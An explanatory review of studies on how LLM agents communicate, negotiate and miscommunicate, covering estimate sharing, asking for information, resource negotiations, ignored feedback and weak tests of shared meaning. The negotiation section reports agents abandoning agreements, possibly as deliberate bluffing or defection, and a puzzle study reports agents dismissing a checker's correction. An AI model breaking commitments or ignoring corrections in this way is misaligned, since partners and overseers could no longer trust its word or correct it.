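Agents that can discuss what their words mean can find differences before they cause a failure, but discussion helps only if the agents exchange the right information. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) gives a small example. One agent knows which type of connector a customer ordered, and another knows which type arrived. The two possible types are equally likely, and the agents have to decide whether the delivery matches the order.

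The first agent knows which type the customer ordered but not which type arrived, so it estimates a 50 percent chance of a match whether the order was for type A or type B. The second agent knows only which type arrived, so it also estimates 50 percent in either case. Both estimates are accurate, but neither agent learns anything from the other's. If the agents instead tell each other the type they know, they can determine whether the delivery matches the order.

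### Facts, estimates and choices

Chu and Shen measure how much information the estimates leave out:

reporting loss = lowest expected error using the agents' estimates − lowest expected error using everything the agents know

We can express the error in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. In the connector example, the estimates leave one bit of uncertainty and the types leave none, so the reporting loss is one bit. The researchers built nine versions of a sensor task with different reporting losses. When agents running the model Qwen3.5-27B exchanged estimates instead of facts, their extra error matched the calculated loss to within 0.03 bits.

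Sharing estimates is enough when each agent has independent evidence about the same question. Suppose two agents read separate sensors on one machine, each sensor is right 70 percent of the time, and both indicate a fault. If the chance of a fault was 50 percent beforehand, each agent puts the odds of a fault at 7 to 3. Multiplying the odds gives 49 to 9, or a probability of about 84 percent, which is what a single agent with both readings would conclude. With three such sensors and an inspection report that all the agents could see, this method gave the exact answer for all 32 patterns of readings.

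Negotiation failed when the agents had to compare what they knew. In a larger version of the connector task, one agent held an order's requirements and the other held a product's specifications. Combining their estimates gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases, while forwarding the specifications gave it in all 60. The Qwen agents calculated their own estimates perfectly, so all of their errors came from exchanging estimates.

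Deciding whether two agents mean the same thing also requires comparing how they use the word. The bank's two agents would learn how each other uses "high-risk" by exchanging their verdicts on payment 417, but not by each saying it was 95 percent sure that they agreed.

Estimates can convey more if the agents take turns. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (Shi, Hussing and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a task in which each clue shifts the estimate by a known amount. Suppose agent A's first clue raises the estimated chance that an action is right from 50 to 70 percent. Agent B's clue can only move this to 55 or 85 percent, so when B says 55, A knows which clue B has. A's second clue then lowers the estimate to 45 percent, and the agents reject the action. If they had shared only their preferred choice, both would have kept saying "accept", because neither agent's own clues could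 reverse the first choice.

This works only if the estimates are *calibrated*, meaning events an agent rates at 70 percent happen about 70 percent of the time. If B exaggerates its confidence, A may infer the wrong clue. When Shi and colleagues had language models solve a maze together, stating probabilities was often no better than naming a move. Correcting the stated probabilities for each model's bias consistently improved the results.

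### Asking and volunteering

An agent that holds many facts also has to know which ones its partner needs. In another of Chu and Shen's tasks, one agent has an error code and the other has a manual with a yes-or-no entry for each code. With 64 codes, sending the whole manual takes 64 bits. If the first agent sends its code instead, the exchange takes 7 bits, 6 for the code and 1 for the reply.

The researchers limited each exchange to 64 tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. When the agent with the code asked first, both Qwen models answered all 100 questions correctly. When the agent with the manual instead sent as many entries as would fit, they answered 74 correctly. Asking first had no advantage when the entries were written more compactly, because the whole manual then fitted into the message.

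Agents sometimes failed to use facts they had been given. A compact manual of 1,024 entries fitted into 256 tokens, but Qwen3.5-27B read the right entry in only 22 of 25 cases. With more room to reason, it got all 25 right. Agents also failed to ask for what they needed. The smaller model Gemma left the error code out of its message in 32 of 50 exchanges, and it did slightly worse than if its partner had simply sent what fitted.

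Peng, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Communication and Verification in LLM Agents towards Collaboration under Information Asymmetry*, compared asking for information with volunteering it more directly. Two agents sit opposite each other and must sort objects into four bins. Each can reach only two of the bins and knows only some of the rules, such as "the bear and the ball go in the same bin". The researchers trained separate agents to ask for rules, to volunteer them, to do both or to do neither. The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved by agents that wrote out their reasoning and were built on Llama 3.1-8B, a small open model. In the last column, a program also filtered out moves that broke the game's rules, contradicted what the agent could already infer, or repeated information.

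| What the agents could do | Solved | Solved with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Ask and volunteer | 58.7 | 89.3 |
| Ask, and answer questions | 56.7 | 82.7 |
| Volunteer only | 37.0 | 65.3 |
| Neither | 38.3 | 54.3 |

Without the filter, agents did better when they asked for information than when they volunteered it, in all six combinations of model and reasoning style that the researchers trained. An agent knows what it is missing but has to guess what its partner lacks. About 79 percent of the rules that agents volunteered were redundant, compared with less than 1 percent when agents shared rules only in reply to a question.

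Asking worked because an agent could see which objects it had no rule for. With a hidden difference such as the one over "high-risk", no rule is visibly missing, so the policy agent would have to volunteer some borderline payments as examples, even if most turned out to be redundant.

Agents also need compatible ways of communicating. When Peng and colleagues paired an agent that could only volunteer information with one that could only ask and answer questions, the pair solved 41.0 percent of puzzles with the filter, fewer than matched pairs of either type. The first agent never asked anything, so the second could never share its rules.

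Some agents did well without communicating. Llama 3.1 agents that neither wrote out their reasoning nor exchanged messages solved 84.7 percent of the puzzles without the filter, more than any agents in the middle column above. They used trial and error and needed about twice as many moves as the best solution. When 30 people played with the agents, teams with a silent agent succeeded almost as often as teams whose agent could ask for and volunteer information (91.1 against 92.2 percent), and took about as many steps. But the silent agent made nearly twice as many failed placements, and people found it more confusing.

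### A negotiation over shared resources

The agents in these puzzles want the same result, but agents that represent different companies or departments often don't. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026) studied pairs of agents that share a supply of resources but earn points separately.

A game has four rounds. In each round, the agents can buy from a shared stock of 10 wood, 10 stone and 6 gold. Each agent has its own budget and three private projects that turn resources into points. The agents exchange up to five messages each and then buy at the same time. If they ask for more of any resource than the stock contains, the round is void and neither earns anything.

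In one scenario, the first agent's best project needs 1 stone and 5 wood, and the second agent's best project needs 5 stone and 1 wood. Each run of either project earns 9 points. Alone, each agent could run its project twice and earn 18 points. Together, they would need 12 stone and 12 wood for this, which is more than the stock. The highest total they can reach is 19 points. In one plan that reaches it, the second agent earns 18 and the first earns 1 by buying gold for a minor project. In another, the first agent earns 12 and the second earns 7. Yao and colleagues measure the conflict by dividing the best joint total by the sum of what the agents could earn alone:

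19 / (18 + 18) = 0.53

A ratio of 1 means both agents can get everything they want. The researchers used ratios of about 0.5, 0.8 and 1, and reported *efficiency*, the points a pair earned as a share of the best joint total.

In the main experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash played 720 games across all six possible pairings. Yao and colleagues compared the results with three baselines. For the first, each model had to find the best joint plan alone, with full information about both agents' projects. The researchers kept only scenarios that every model solved on the first attempt, so difficulty with the calculation does not explain the pairs' failures.

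The second baseline used pairs of the same model that played without exchanging messages. The table compares them with same-model pairs that could exchange messages.

| Conflict ratio | Efficiency without talk (%) | Efficiency with talk (%) | Void rounds without talk (%) | Void rounds with talk (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18.0 | 63.2 | 78.2 | 30.5 |
| 0.8 | 29.0 | 75.3 | 67.0 | 18.8 |
| 1.0 | 56.8 | 87.2 | 38.5 | 8.8 |

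Talking helped even when the agents' interests did not conflict, because there could be several good plans and both agents had to choose the same one. In these cases, the pairs that talked still scored about an eighth fewer points than a single informed agent could have.

At the highest level of conflict, a mixed pair did better than either model paired with itself. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 mini reached 79.8 percent efficiency together, compared with 63.7 percent for two Sonnets and 68.2 percent for two GPT-5 minis. Without conflict, a weak partner mattered more. GPT-5 mini reached 94.0 percent with a copy of itself and 87.4 percent with Qwen.

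In the third baseline, both agents saw all the projects before they started talking.

### Four ways the negotiations failed

Some pairs failed because one agent had lost their shared history. In half of the games, the researchers erased one agent's memory after each round, as if it were a new partner. With these resets, the share of rounds in which pairs found the best joint total was 7.7 percentage points lower for Qwen and 6.3 points lower for GPT-5 mini. Sonnet pairs did slightly better with the resets, possibly because they used more of their available messages to rebuild what they had lost.

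A pair's shared history can also keep it from reaching a better agreement. Yao and colleagues use *anchoring* to mean staying with an early proposal when a better one is available. After a round that had worked but could have gone better, agents who kept the same partner repeated their purchases 40.7 percent of the time, compared with 15.9 percent after a reset. Agents adopted some proposals before they knew enough to judge them. In the first round, they exactly followed about one in five explicit proposals, which usually came in the opening message.

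By contrast, the pairs repeated their purchases after only 0.6 percent of void rounds. They corrected obvious failures but kept arrangements that were merely poor. Agents could similarly keep a poor agreement about a word's meaning while every task appeared to finish normally.

Other pairs divided a resource equally in 12.5 percent of rounds, and nearly half of those rounds missed the best joint total. In one exchange, an agent explained that 6 stone would let it run a project twice for 18 points. Its partner also wanted 6, and they settled on 5 each without working out which plan was worth more.

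An equal division isn't always a failure of communication, though. In the scenario above, a division that gives each agent 9 points has a total of 18, only one point below the best. Both 19-point plans leave one agent with fewer than 9 points, and each agent was instructed to maximise its own score. Efficiency is therefore a fairer measure than the share of rounds in which a pair reached the best total.

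In the fourth failure, agents reached an agreement and then broke it. In one game with the same two projects, an agent proposed taking 2 stone and 8 wood and leaving 8 stone and 2 wood for its partner. The partner accepted and bought its share. The first agent then recalculated its purchase from scratch, noticed that 10 wood would let it run its project twice, and bought 10. Together they had bought 12 wood, so the round was void and both agents earned nothing instead of 9 points each.

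Yao and colleagues call this "proposer amnesia" and attribute it to a failure to connect the agreed quantities with the later purchase. The agent's private reasoning still included part of the conversation, that the partner would take between 5 and 8 stone "as discussed", but omitted that the partner would take 2 wood and that the agent's own limit was 8.

Some agents may have broken agreements deliberately rather than because they forgot them. The standard instructions included an example of private reasoning in which the agent decides to bluff. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet distinguished deliberate defection from failures of understanding.

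### Failures of meaning and failures of commitment

A broken agreement can look like a misunderstanding to an observer, because in both cases an agent does something its partner did not expect. To tell them apart, Yao and colleagues had language models read every game and label each round. A round has *misaligned mental models* if the agents hold incompatible beliefs about the rules, the resources or each other's projects and don't resolve them. It has *agreement abandonment* if an agent publicly makes a specific commitment and then acts otherwise without warning. Wanting the same resource is not enough for either label.

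In one round with misaligned beliefs, two agents disagreed because they used the same label for different projects. The game used the names "project_a", "project_b" and "project_c" for every agent's projects, although the projects differed. One agent said that project_c required 2 stone, and the other replied that project_c required 5 gold. Each was right about its own project and treated the other's statement as a mistake about the rules. The agents could have avoided this by putting the owner's name before each label, as van Diggelen and colleagues do with their terms.

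In another game, an agent proposed a plan based on a wrong idea of its partner's project_b. The partner replied that its own project_b needed 1 gold and 6 wood, and suggested different quantities. Its use of the word "my" was enough to show which project the label referred to. The first agent accepted the new quantities, and the pair reached the best joint total.

In the third baseline, Yao and colleagues ran 120 games with GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash in which both agents could see all the projects. This shows how far information alone can solve these problems.

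The table compares these games with the same pair's ordinary ones, in percent.

| | Projects private | All projects visible |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds with misaligned beliefs | 37.5 | 1.0 |
| Rounds with an abandoned agreement | 14.8 | 13.8 |
| Improvable purchases repeated unchanged | 23.1 | 46.7 |
| Rounds with a poor equal split | 5.0 | 1.7 |
| Void rounds | 12.3 | 8.1 |
| Efficiency | 79.6 | 85.3 |
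| Rounds that reached the best joint total | 52.9 | 50.0 |

Letting the agents see everything almost eliminated misaligned beliefs and poor equal splits. It hardly affected abandoned agreements, and it doubled anchoring, apparently because the agents settled on a plan early and then stopped negotiating. The labels for misaligned beliefs and abandoned agreements are only moderately reliable. On 40 rounds that people also labelled, the judging model's labels matched theirs with a score of 0.53 for misaligned beliefs and 0.63 for abandoned agreements, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the fall in misaligned beliefs, from 37.5 to 1.0 percent, is too large to be explained by labelling errors.

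An operator could separate the two kinds of failure by asking each agent, privately and before it acts, to write down what the pair agreed. If the accounts differ, the agents never had the same agreement. If the accounts match and an agent then does something else, it has broken a commitment it understood. Writing the agreement down might also remind a forgetful agent to keep it, which would help in practice but hide how often the agent would otherwise forget.

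The remedies differ too. Negotiating further about what "8 wood" means would not have helped the agent that bought 10, but a few lines of code could have compared its order with the recorded agreement and rejected it. As with a locked schema, code can't check an agreement about "high-risk" as easily.

Instructions to the agents had mixed results. In 20 high-conflict games between Qwen and Sonnet, telling the agents to begin by sharing their projects cut void rounds from 28.7 to 17.5 percent and raised the share of rounds with the best joint total from 20.7 to 28.8 percent. Telling them to think about their partner's goals lowered that share to 16.3 percent. With so few games, these differences are only suggestive.

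### Ignoring feedback

Yao and colleagues' agents nearly always changed course after a void round, but older agents were less responsive. In *PARLEY*, Hernandez and Wilson (2026) tested pairs of agents running GPT-4o, a 2024 model, on four cooperative puzzles, with 100 conversations per puzzle. They then added instructions on how to collaborate and repeated the puzzles with 50 conversations each. The last two columns give the percentage of conversations that succeeded.

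| Puzzle | What separates the agents | Original | With added instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tangrams | One sees a sequence of abstract shapes, and the other has to reproduce it | 34 | 46 |
| Map | One sees the map, and the other moves | 55 | 68 |
| Grid | One can place only X, and the other only O | 73 | 80 |
| Scenes | Each sees a different version of one picture | 80 | 88 |
| All puzzles | | 60.5 | 70.5 |

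The tangram puzzle most closely resembles negotiating a vocabulary, because the shapes have no names and the agents must find descriptions they both understand. It was also the hardest. People succeed 78 to 96 percent of the time in related tasks, although the formats differ too much for an exact comparison.

GPT-4o also read the conversations and listed 1,621 errors, which the researchers grouped by similarity into six types:

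- Verification (34.7 percent of errors): the agents failed to check their progress or declared success too early.
- Feedback (21.2 percent): they received a correction but did not act on it.
- Grounding (17.4 percent): they gave vague or repetitive descriptions that did not establish a shared understanding.
- Progress tracking (15.1 percent): they lost track of what they had already tried.
- Spatial reasoning (6.0 percent): they gave directions that the layout made impossible.
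- Visual interpretation (5.6 percent): they misread the image.

Verification errors were the most common type, but feedback errors were more closely associated with failure. Verification errors appeared in 89.3 percent of successful conversations and 70.3 percent of failed ones, perhaps because successful pairs checked their work more often and so had more chances to make a mistake. Feedback errors appeared in 21.5 percent of successful conversations and 78.5 percent of failed ones. In one tangram conversation, an agent submitted the sequence C-B-E-F and learned that two shapes were wrong. It tried another sequence, which also had two wrong shapes, and then submitted C-B-E-F again. In a grid puzzle, the checking tool reported one remaining difference, and both agents concluded that the tool was wrong.

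This is a problem for any method that relies on learning from interaction. The waiter and customer in Chocron and Schorlemmer's experiments improve because a fixed formula lowers the weight of an interpretation when it fails. A language model has no such formula for a conversation, so it can reuse an interpretation that the conversation has already shown to be wrong.

The added instructions had one part for each type of error. For example, they told the agents to treat a first interpretation as a hypothesis, never to resubmit a rejected answer, and to change strategy after two failures. The overall gain of 10 points is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.019), although the gain on each puzzle could be. Hernandez and Wilson tested all the instructions together and did not compare them with a general appeal to be careful, so the experiment doesn't show which instructions helped or whether a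 general appeal would have worked as well. The results cover only GPT-4o, and some of its errors came more from poor visual perception than from poor collaboration.

### Taking instructions literally

Feedback arrives after an action, so a listener has to work out what the speaker meant before acting. VanderHoeven, Nath and Krishnaswamy (2026), in *Flout at Your Own Risk*, studied this with a building task. Three directors each see one side of a Lego structure and tell a builder, who sees none of the sides, where to put the blocks.

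In one recording of people doing this task, the participants disagree about colour words. One director says, "The yellow that we have, for me it is showing green." The builder holds up blocks and keeps asking about them until the answers are consistent. The directors contradict each other until one says "the long", which identifies the block by its shape and avoids the disputed colour word. They settle the matter in about half a minute.

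In the researchers' simulation, language models played all the roles in text for 20 turns. A single builder with all three views finished with 92 to 93 percent of the blocks in place. When directors and a builder all had the same three views but had to work through instructions, they finished with 40 to 46 percent. The single builder also received three correct moves to choose from at each step, and the paper describes no such help for the team, so the difference may overstate how much communication reduced performance.

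Newer models may do better, but there is little evidence yet. Chu and Shen, Peng and colleagues, Yao and colleagues, Hernandez and Wilson, and VanderHoeven and colleagues all used small or older models, and none reported results for the leading models of late 2026. VanderHoeven and colleagues repeated the full-information test with the newer GPT-5.6-Luna, which finished with 92.7 percent of the blocks in place when working alone and 42.6 percent when working as a team, no better than GPT-5.4-mini.

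The researchers then gave each director only one view and varied how the builder listened. A *literal* listener takes words at face value, while a *pragmatic* listener also considers why the speaker chose them, as the travel agent did when it inferred from "vehicle" that the rental agent did not mean a motorhome. With GPT-4.1-mini in every role, teams added 5.8 percentage points to the structure under the standard prompt, 6.4 when the prompt told the builder to be literal, and 8.7 when it told the builder to be pragmatic. With GPT-5.4-mini as the directors, the pragmatic prompt made no clear difference.

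VanderHoeven and colleagues conclude that GPT-4.1-mini interprets instructions literally by default, and that GPT-5.4-mini gives instructions clear enough for a literal listener. The evidence is weak. The 8.7 points are only just distinguishable from 5.8 (p ≈ 0.05), and the benefit disappeared when the builder lost a tool that few working agents have, which estimated how far each instruction would advance the structure.

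The study is more informative about which faulty instructions a listener can recover from. The researchers use the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of conversation, which ask speakers to be truthful, relevant, clear and neither too brief nor too long. They turn these into two conditions. An instruction is *admissible* if everything it asserts is true of what the speaker sees and at least some of it is new. For the other condition, let S be the facts that the words could convey under any reading, K the facts the speaker knows, and N the known facts that the board does not yet show. Then, counting the facts in each set:

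recoverability = |S ∩ K| / |S ∪ N|

Suppose a director still has to convey a block's colour and its position. An instruction that conveys only these two facts scores 2/2 = 1. One that leaves out the colour scores 1/2. An ambiguous instruction that conveys both facts but can also be read as adding two false ones scores 2/4. Strictly, the false reading also makes the instruction inadmissible, so the two conditions overlap more than VanderHoeven and colleagues suggest.

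The experiments broadly support the distinction. Moves succeeded more often when instructions got the block's colour, size and layer right, although the correlation was weak. Directors whose side was already complete sometimes kept asking for changes, and following those requests led to more failed moves with both builders. Long instructions reduced GPT-4.1-mini's success but not GPT-5.4-mini's, and two instructions in one message caused little trouble for either. A better listener can apparently ignore extra words and choose between possible meanings, but it can't recover a fact that the speaker got wrong.

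A better listener may even make such errors harder to notice. With GPT-4.1-mini as the builder, 23 percent of turns ended in a failed move or a request for clarification, compared with 9 percent with GPT-5.4-mini. But the share of moves with the highest correctness scores hardly changed, at 24.7 and 25.8 percent. The main change was in moves that were legal but not fully right, which rose from 52 to 65 percent. GPT-5.4-mini more often found a legal move to make from a faulty instruction, so fewer faults caused a visible failure.

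## Tests that agents can pass while meaning different things

Someone has to look for misunderstandings that cause no visible failure. Three checks are common because they are easy to run: the receiver restates the message in other words, a program translates it into the other vocabulary and back, or the operator watches whether the task succeeds. Each catches some errors, but two agents can pass all three while applying a term to different cases.

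### Restating a message in other words

Suppose the bank makes the execution agent restate every instruction before acting. When told to "flag high-risk cases", it replies, "I will mark the payments that carry a serious danger of fraud." The policy agent approves. But each agent reads "serious danger" the way it reads "high-risk", so the gap of 20 payments remains. The paraphrase does rule out some errors. If the execution agent had thought that "flag" meant holding the money, it would probably have said "hold" instead of "mark", which would have revealed the difference.

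Like an acknowledgement, a restatement is more useful if it names a borderline case and a verdict on it. If the execution agent said it would let payment 417 through, the policy agent would object at once. An easy case, such as a payment to a known fraudster, would not reveal the difference in meaning because both agents would flag it.

Agents can interpret the same text differently. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), three models judged 5,000 responses against OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour. Each pair of models agreed on between 68 and 77 percent of the responses. Claude 4 Sonnet found fault with 48.1 percent and o3 with 35.5 percent. The researchers checked the disagreements and attribute most of them to different interpretations of the rules, not to oversights.

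A restatement is also weaker evidence if its writer knows what it ought to contain. Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026) studied this in *claimcheck* using formal specifications, which define what a program must do. A program can meet a specification that is wrong. If someone wants a program that sorts a list, but the specification requires only that the output be in increasing order, a program that always returns an empty list will pass.

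In one method, a model restates the specification in plain English without seeing the original requirement, and a second model compares the restatement with the requirement. One requirement was to remove the front element of a list. The first model restated the specification as removing the last element, and the second model detected the mismatch.

The researchers tested the method on 3,234 pairs of requirements and formal texts. When they let the first model see the requirement, the share of mismatches that the method caught fell by 6.0 to 8.8 percentage points, depending on the formal language. Seeing the requirement had apparently biased the model's restatements towards it.

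The evidence that two steps are better than one is more mixed. The method beat a single model that saw both texts and had the same guidance, but mainly by raising fewer false alarms. In the formal language Lean, it caught fewer mismatches than the single model, 88.4 percent compared with 95.9 percent.

A blind restatement is also useful only if the original text is precise. A third model that saw only "flag high-risk cases" would produce another vague sentence. But if the execution agent wrote down its working rule, such as "flag if severity is 3 or more", the third model could describe that rule in plain words, and the policy agent could compare the description with what it meant.

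### When the definition is right and the verdicts are wrong

The policy agent could ask for a definition instead. If a person replied "any payment with at least one recorded concern", we would usually conclude that they could apply the term. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) shows that this inference is unsafe for language models. Seven models defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2 percent of the definitions were correct. After defining a concept correctly, the models still misclassified about 28 percent of examples, compared with 50 percent for guessing. They also failed 40 percent of the tasks that asked them to produce an example. For example, GPT-4o explained the ABAB rhyme scheme correctly and then wrote lines that did not rhyme.

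*PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) found a similar problem in five newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It used puzzles in which a hidden rule turns one coloured grid into another. Each model wrote the rule as a program and separately answered other questions about the puzzle, such as whether a new pair of grids followed the rule. On the main set of puzzles, when the program was correct but another answer was wrong, the wrong answer agreed with the program only 21 percent of the time. In the remaining cases, the model had stated the right rule but not followed it.

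The models had the most trouble rejecting wrong answers that people had given. On 50 new puzzles, they accepted 47 to 71 percent of these as correct. When the researchers made wrong answers by pairing a grid with the answer to a different example, the models accepted only 3 to 24 percent. People's errors often come from a related but incorrect rule, so they look nearly right. Some may fit another rule that explains the examples equally well, and a model that accepts one of these has read the puzzle differently rather than misapplied its rule. The dispute over payment 417 is of this kind, since a sensible but narrower rule would let the payment through.

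### Translating there and back

For translators, Janz and colleagues make the round trip the default test. A message passes if it comes back unchanged.

In the earlier telecoms example, the company's monitoring agent reports 160 working links, 30 degraded and 10 down. In a variation on this example, the repair agent has three words of its own: "working", "impaired" for a link that loses some traffic, and "failed" for one that carries none. The translator swaps the last two, so it translates "degraded" as "failed" and "down" as "impaired".

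| Actual state of the link | Monitoring agent sends | Repair agent receives | Repair agent expects | After translation back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loses some traffic | degraded | failed | no traffic | degraded |
| Carries no traffic | down | impaired | some traffic lost | down |

All 200 messages return unchanged. But if the company can repair only ten links that day and the repair agent starts with the "failed" ones, it will send all ten crews to links that still carry traffic and leave the dead ones unrepaired.

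We can write the forward translation as T and the return translation as U. The test checks that

U(T(x)) = x for every word x

Any translator T that gives each word a different counterpart passes the test if U undoes T. With three words on each side, there are 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 such translators, and only one is right. With ten words, there are 3,628,800. The test therefore shows that no distinction has been lost, but not that any word has the right counterpart. Starting from the repair agent's side doesn't help, because the swap cancels out in that direction too.

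The test also rejects good translators. The earlier, coarser translator, which correctly turned both "degraded" and "down" into "faulty", returns only the 160 messages about working links unchanged, so it scores 80 percent while the swapped translator scores 100. Yet ten crews sent to random links that the coarse translator labeled "faulty" would reach 2.5 links that were down on average, compared with none under the swapped translation. If an engineer relaxed the test to require only that the returned message cover the original, both translators would pass.

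Janz and colleagues warn that a correspondence can be faithful in form and still wrong where the receiver uses it. But as a remedy they prescribe the round trip, which never involves the receiver's use of the message. They also suggest drawing test messages from live systems. This would help to find words the translator cannot handle, but it would not expose the swap, however many messages were tested.

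Round trips are more informative when the return translation is independent of the forward one. If a separate agent wrote the return rules without seeing the forward rules, it might translate "failed" as "down", which would reveal the mismatch. In the proposed workflow, both directions come from one agreed list of correspondences, so an error in the list affects both.

This may explain why round trips work better in ordinary translation. Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026), in *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, had language models translate English passages into other languages and back. They compared the results with ratings from LMArena, a site where people judge models' answers. Across six model variants, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.94. A model has to interpret a passage again to translate it back, so an earlier error may show up.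 Skorobogat and colleagues concede that an accurate translation back into English does not guarantee that the translation in between was correct.

Ranking whole systems is also easier than checking one message. *INVAR-Agri* (2026), a paper on multilingual manuals for farm machinery, reviews earlier studies in which round-trip scores tracked human ratings well for whole systems but only weakly for single sentences. In one early example, the idiom "tit for tat" came back perfectly from a bad translation. The paper also cites a study of 52 users in which seeing the back-translation raised their confidence but not the quality of their translations. In another study, back-translation helped physicians detect a critical error in a medication instruction more often than an automatic quality estimate did.

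A better test for the network starts with a link that an engineer has measured and found dead. The monitoring agent sends its report on the link through the translator, and the engineer asks the repair agent how much traffic it expects the link to carry. If the repair agent answers "most of it", the engineer has found the swap with a single message.

### Success at the task

At the bank, success at the task is weak evidence that the agents agree on meanings, because nobody sees the 20 missed payments. It should be stronger evidence when the agents learn of every failure. Atencia and Schorlemmer's travel agent, which learned what "accommodation" meant from completed bookings, relied on the assumption that agents do learn of every failure.

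*Successful Misunderstandings* (Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues, 2025) tests the assumption with a signalling game. The sender sees a red or green light, and the receiver, in a separate environment, opens or closes a switch. Each colour has one correct action. Both agents gain a point if the receiver chooses that action and lose a point otherwise.

The agents take turns as sender and receiver, and nobody tells them which action suits which colour. The sender never sees the action, and the receiver never sees the light. Each agent keeps a running total of the points earned by each pairing of colour and signal when it sends, and of signal and action when it receives. Over time, it comes to favour the choices with the highest totals.

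The researchers ran 10,000 rounds, changed who could play with whom, and ran another 10,000. They repeated each main experiment 1,000 times. The table gives average results at the end of each stage. "Agreement" is their measure of how similarly the agents interpret signals.

| First stage | Reward | Agreement | Second stage | Reward | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents | 1.00 | 0.48 | A third joins | 0.80 | 0.80 |
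| Three agents, all interacting | 0.99 | 0.98 | A fourth joins | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Three agents, two of whom never interact | 0.99 | 0.68 | All interact | 0.71 | 0.76 |

Pairs earned the full reward although their interpretations matched, on average, only about half the time. In about 40 percent of the repetitions, the receiver always did what the sender would have done on receiving the same signal, and in another 40 percent it never did. Kondylidis and colleagues call the second outcome a *successful misunderstanding*.

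When a third agent joined, the average reward settled at 0.80. Since a failure loses a point, about 90 percent of rounds succeeded. The groups that struggled were those whose original pair had misunderstood each other.

### One misunderstanding, signal by signal

Suppose red requires opening the switch and green requires closing it. Agents A and B have settled on the following habits:

- A sends K1 for red and K2 for green. When A receives K1 it closes the switch, and when it receives K2 it opens it.
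- B sends K2 for red and K1 for green. When B receives K1 it opens the switch, and when it receives K2 it closes it.

There are only four possible rounds.

| Sender | Light | Signal | Receiver's action | Result | What the sender would have done with that signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | red | K1 | B opens | right | close |
| A | green | K2 | B closes | right | open |
| B | red | K2 | A opens | right | close |
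| B | green | K1 | A closes | right | open |

The pair uses one code when A sends and the opposite code when B sends. Neither agent can detect this from its own records. A knows that it earns a point when it sends K1 for red, and also when it receives K1 and closes the switch. These habits conflict only because red requires opening the switch, and A has never learned that.

If A assumes that B uses K1 the same way A does, A will conclude that red calls for closing the switch, which is the opposite of the truth. The mistake does no harm until A, acting alone, faces a red light and a switch.

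The problem appears when a third agent, C, joins. A sends K1 for red and B sends K1 for green, so C cannot read K1 correctly from both unless it keeps a separate code for each partner, which these agents do not do. If A and B kept their codes, C's exchanges with them would fail half the time. On average, four of the six possible pairings of sender and receiver would then succeed, for a reward of (4 − 2)/6, or about 0.33. To do better, A and B would have to abandon codes that always work between them.

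Earlier experiments with neural networks had found separate codes of this kind. In Bouchacourt and Baroni's *Miss Tools and Mr Fruit* (2019), one agent had a fruit, the other had two tools, and they had to choose the better tool. Either agent could have either role. According to the survey *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020), the agents nevertheless used different codes depending on which of them described the fruit.

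Graesser, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Emergent Linguistic Phenomena in Multi-Agent Communication Games*, found an easy way to expose the difference, which is to have each agent play with a copy of itself. Two agents each saw half of a picture and chose one of ten captions after exchanging messages. They did well together, but with copies of themselves their success rate fell to 10 percent, the level of chance. In groups of three or more, agents did as well with copies of themselves as with others. Agent A in the example would fail the same test, because it would send K1 for red and then close the switch.

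Language-model agents that write English are unlikely to completely swap the meanings of two ordinary words, since they learned to read and write those words from the same text. Such swaps are probably more likely with codes and abbreviations that agents invent between themselves.

### Why a third agent helps

Kondylidis and colleagues conclude from their experiments that shared interpretations require at least three agents, each able to interact with every other. They do not prove this. Our own derivation here shows why three agents are enough and that the second condition is stricter than necessary.

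Assume that there are exactly as many signals as states, and that every agent sends a different signal for each state. Assume also that whenever two agents interact, every message succeeds in both directions. Let w_A(s) be the signal that A sends in state s. Let r_B(k) be B's reading of signal k, meaning the state for which B's action would be right. If B always reads A correctly, then

r_B(w_A(s)) = s for every state s

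B's reading is therefore A's code in reverse. If C also reads A correctly, C's reading is the same code in reverse. A uses every signal there is, so B and C must read every signal alike:

r_B = r_C

When three agents, A, B and C, all understand one another's signals, B and C must read signals the same way because they both read A correctly. A and C must also read alike because they both read B correctly, so all three share one reading. Each agent also gives a signal the same meaning when sending it as when reading it, because A's sending code is the reverse of B's reading, and A and B read alike. With only two agents, each sender has only one reader, so this argument does not apply.

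The argument extends to larger networks, where a line joins every two agents that interact. Two agents with a common partner read alike, so any two agents joined by a route with an even number of steps read alike. Now suppose the network is connected and contains an *odd cycle*, a closed loop with an odd number of agents. If the route between two agents has an odd number of steps, we can make it even by adding a detour that goes to the loop, once around it, and back the same way. The trips to and from the loop add an even number of steps, and the loop adds an odd number. Every pair therefore has an even route, and all the agents read alike.

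A connected network without an odd cycle splits into two groups, with each agent interacting only with members of the other group. Each group can then interpret messages in its own way while every message still succeeds. The smallest such network is a pair of agents. Another is three agents, two of whom never interact with each other. Those two should interpret messages the same way because they share a partner, and each should match the third agent by chance in half of the repetitions. Averaged over the three pairs, the expected agreement is (1 + ½ + ½)/3 = 0.67, close to the measured 0.68.

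The experiment with four agents in two groups fits the derivation less closely. Members of a group should have agreed completely, but their average agreement was 0.86, so some runs must have departed from the assumptions. Still, as the derivation predicts, having more agents did not prevent successful misunderstandings, and the average reward fell to 0.68 once everyone could interact.

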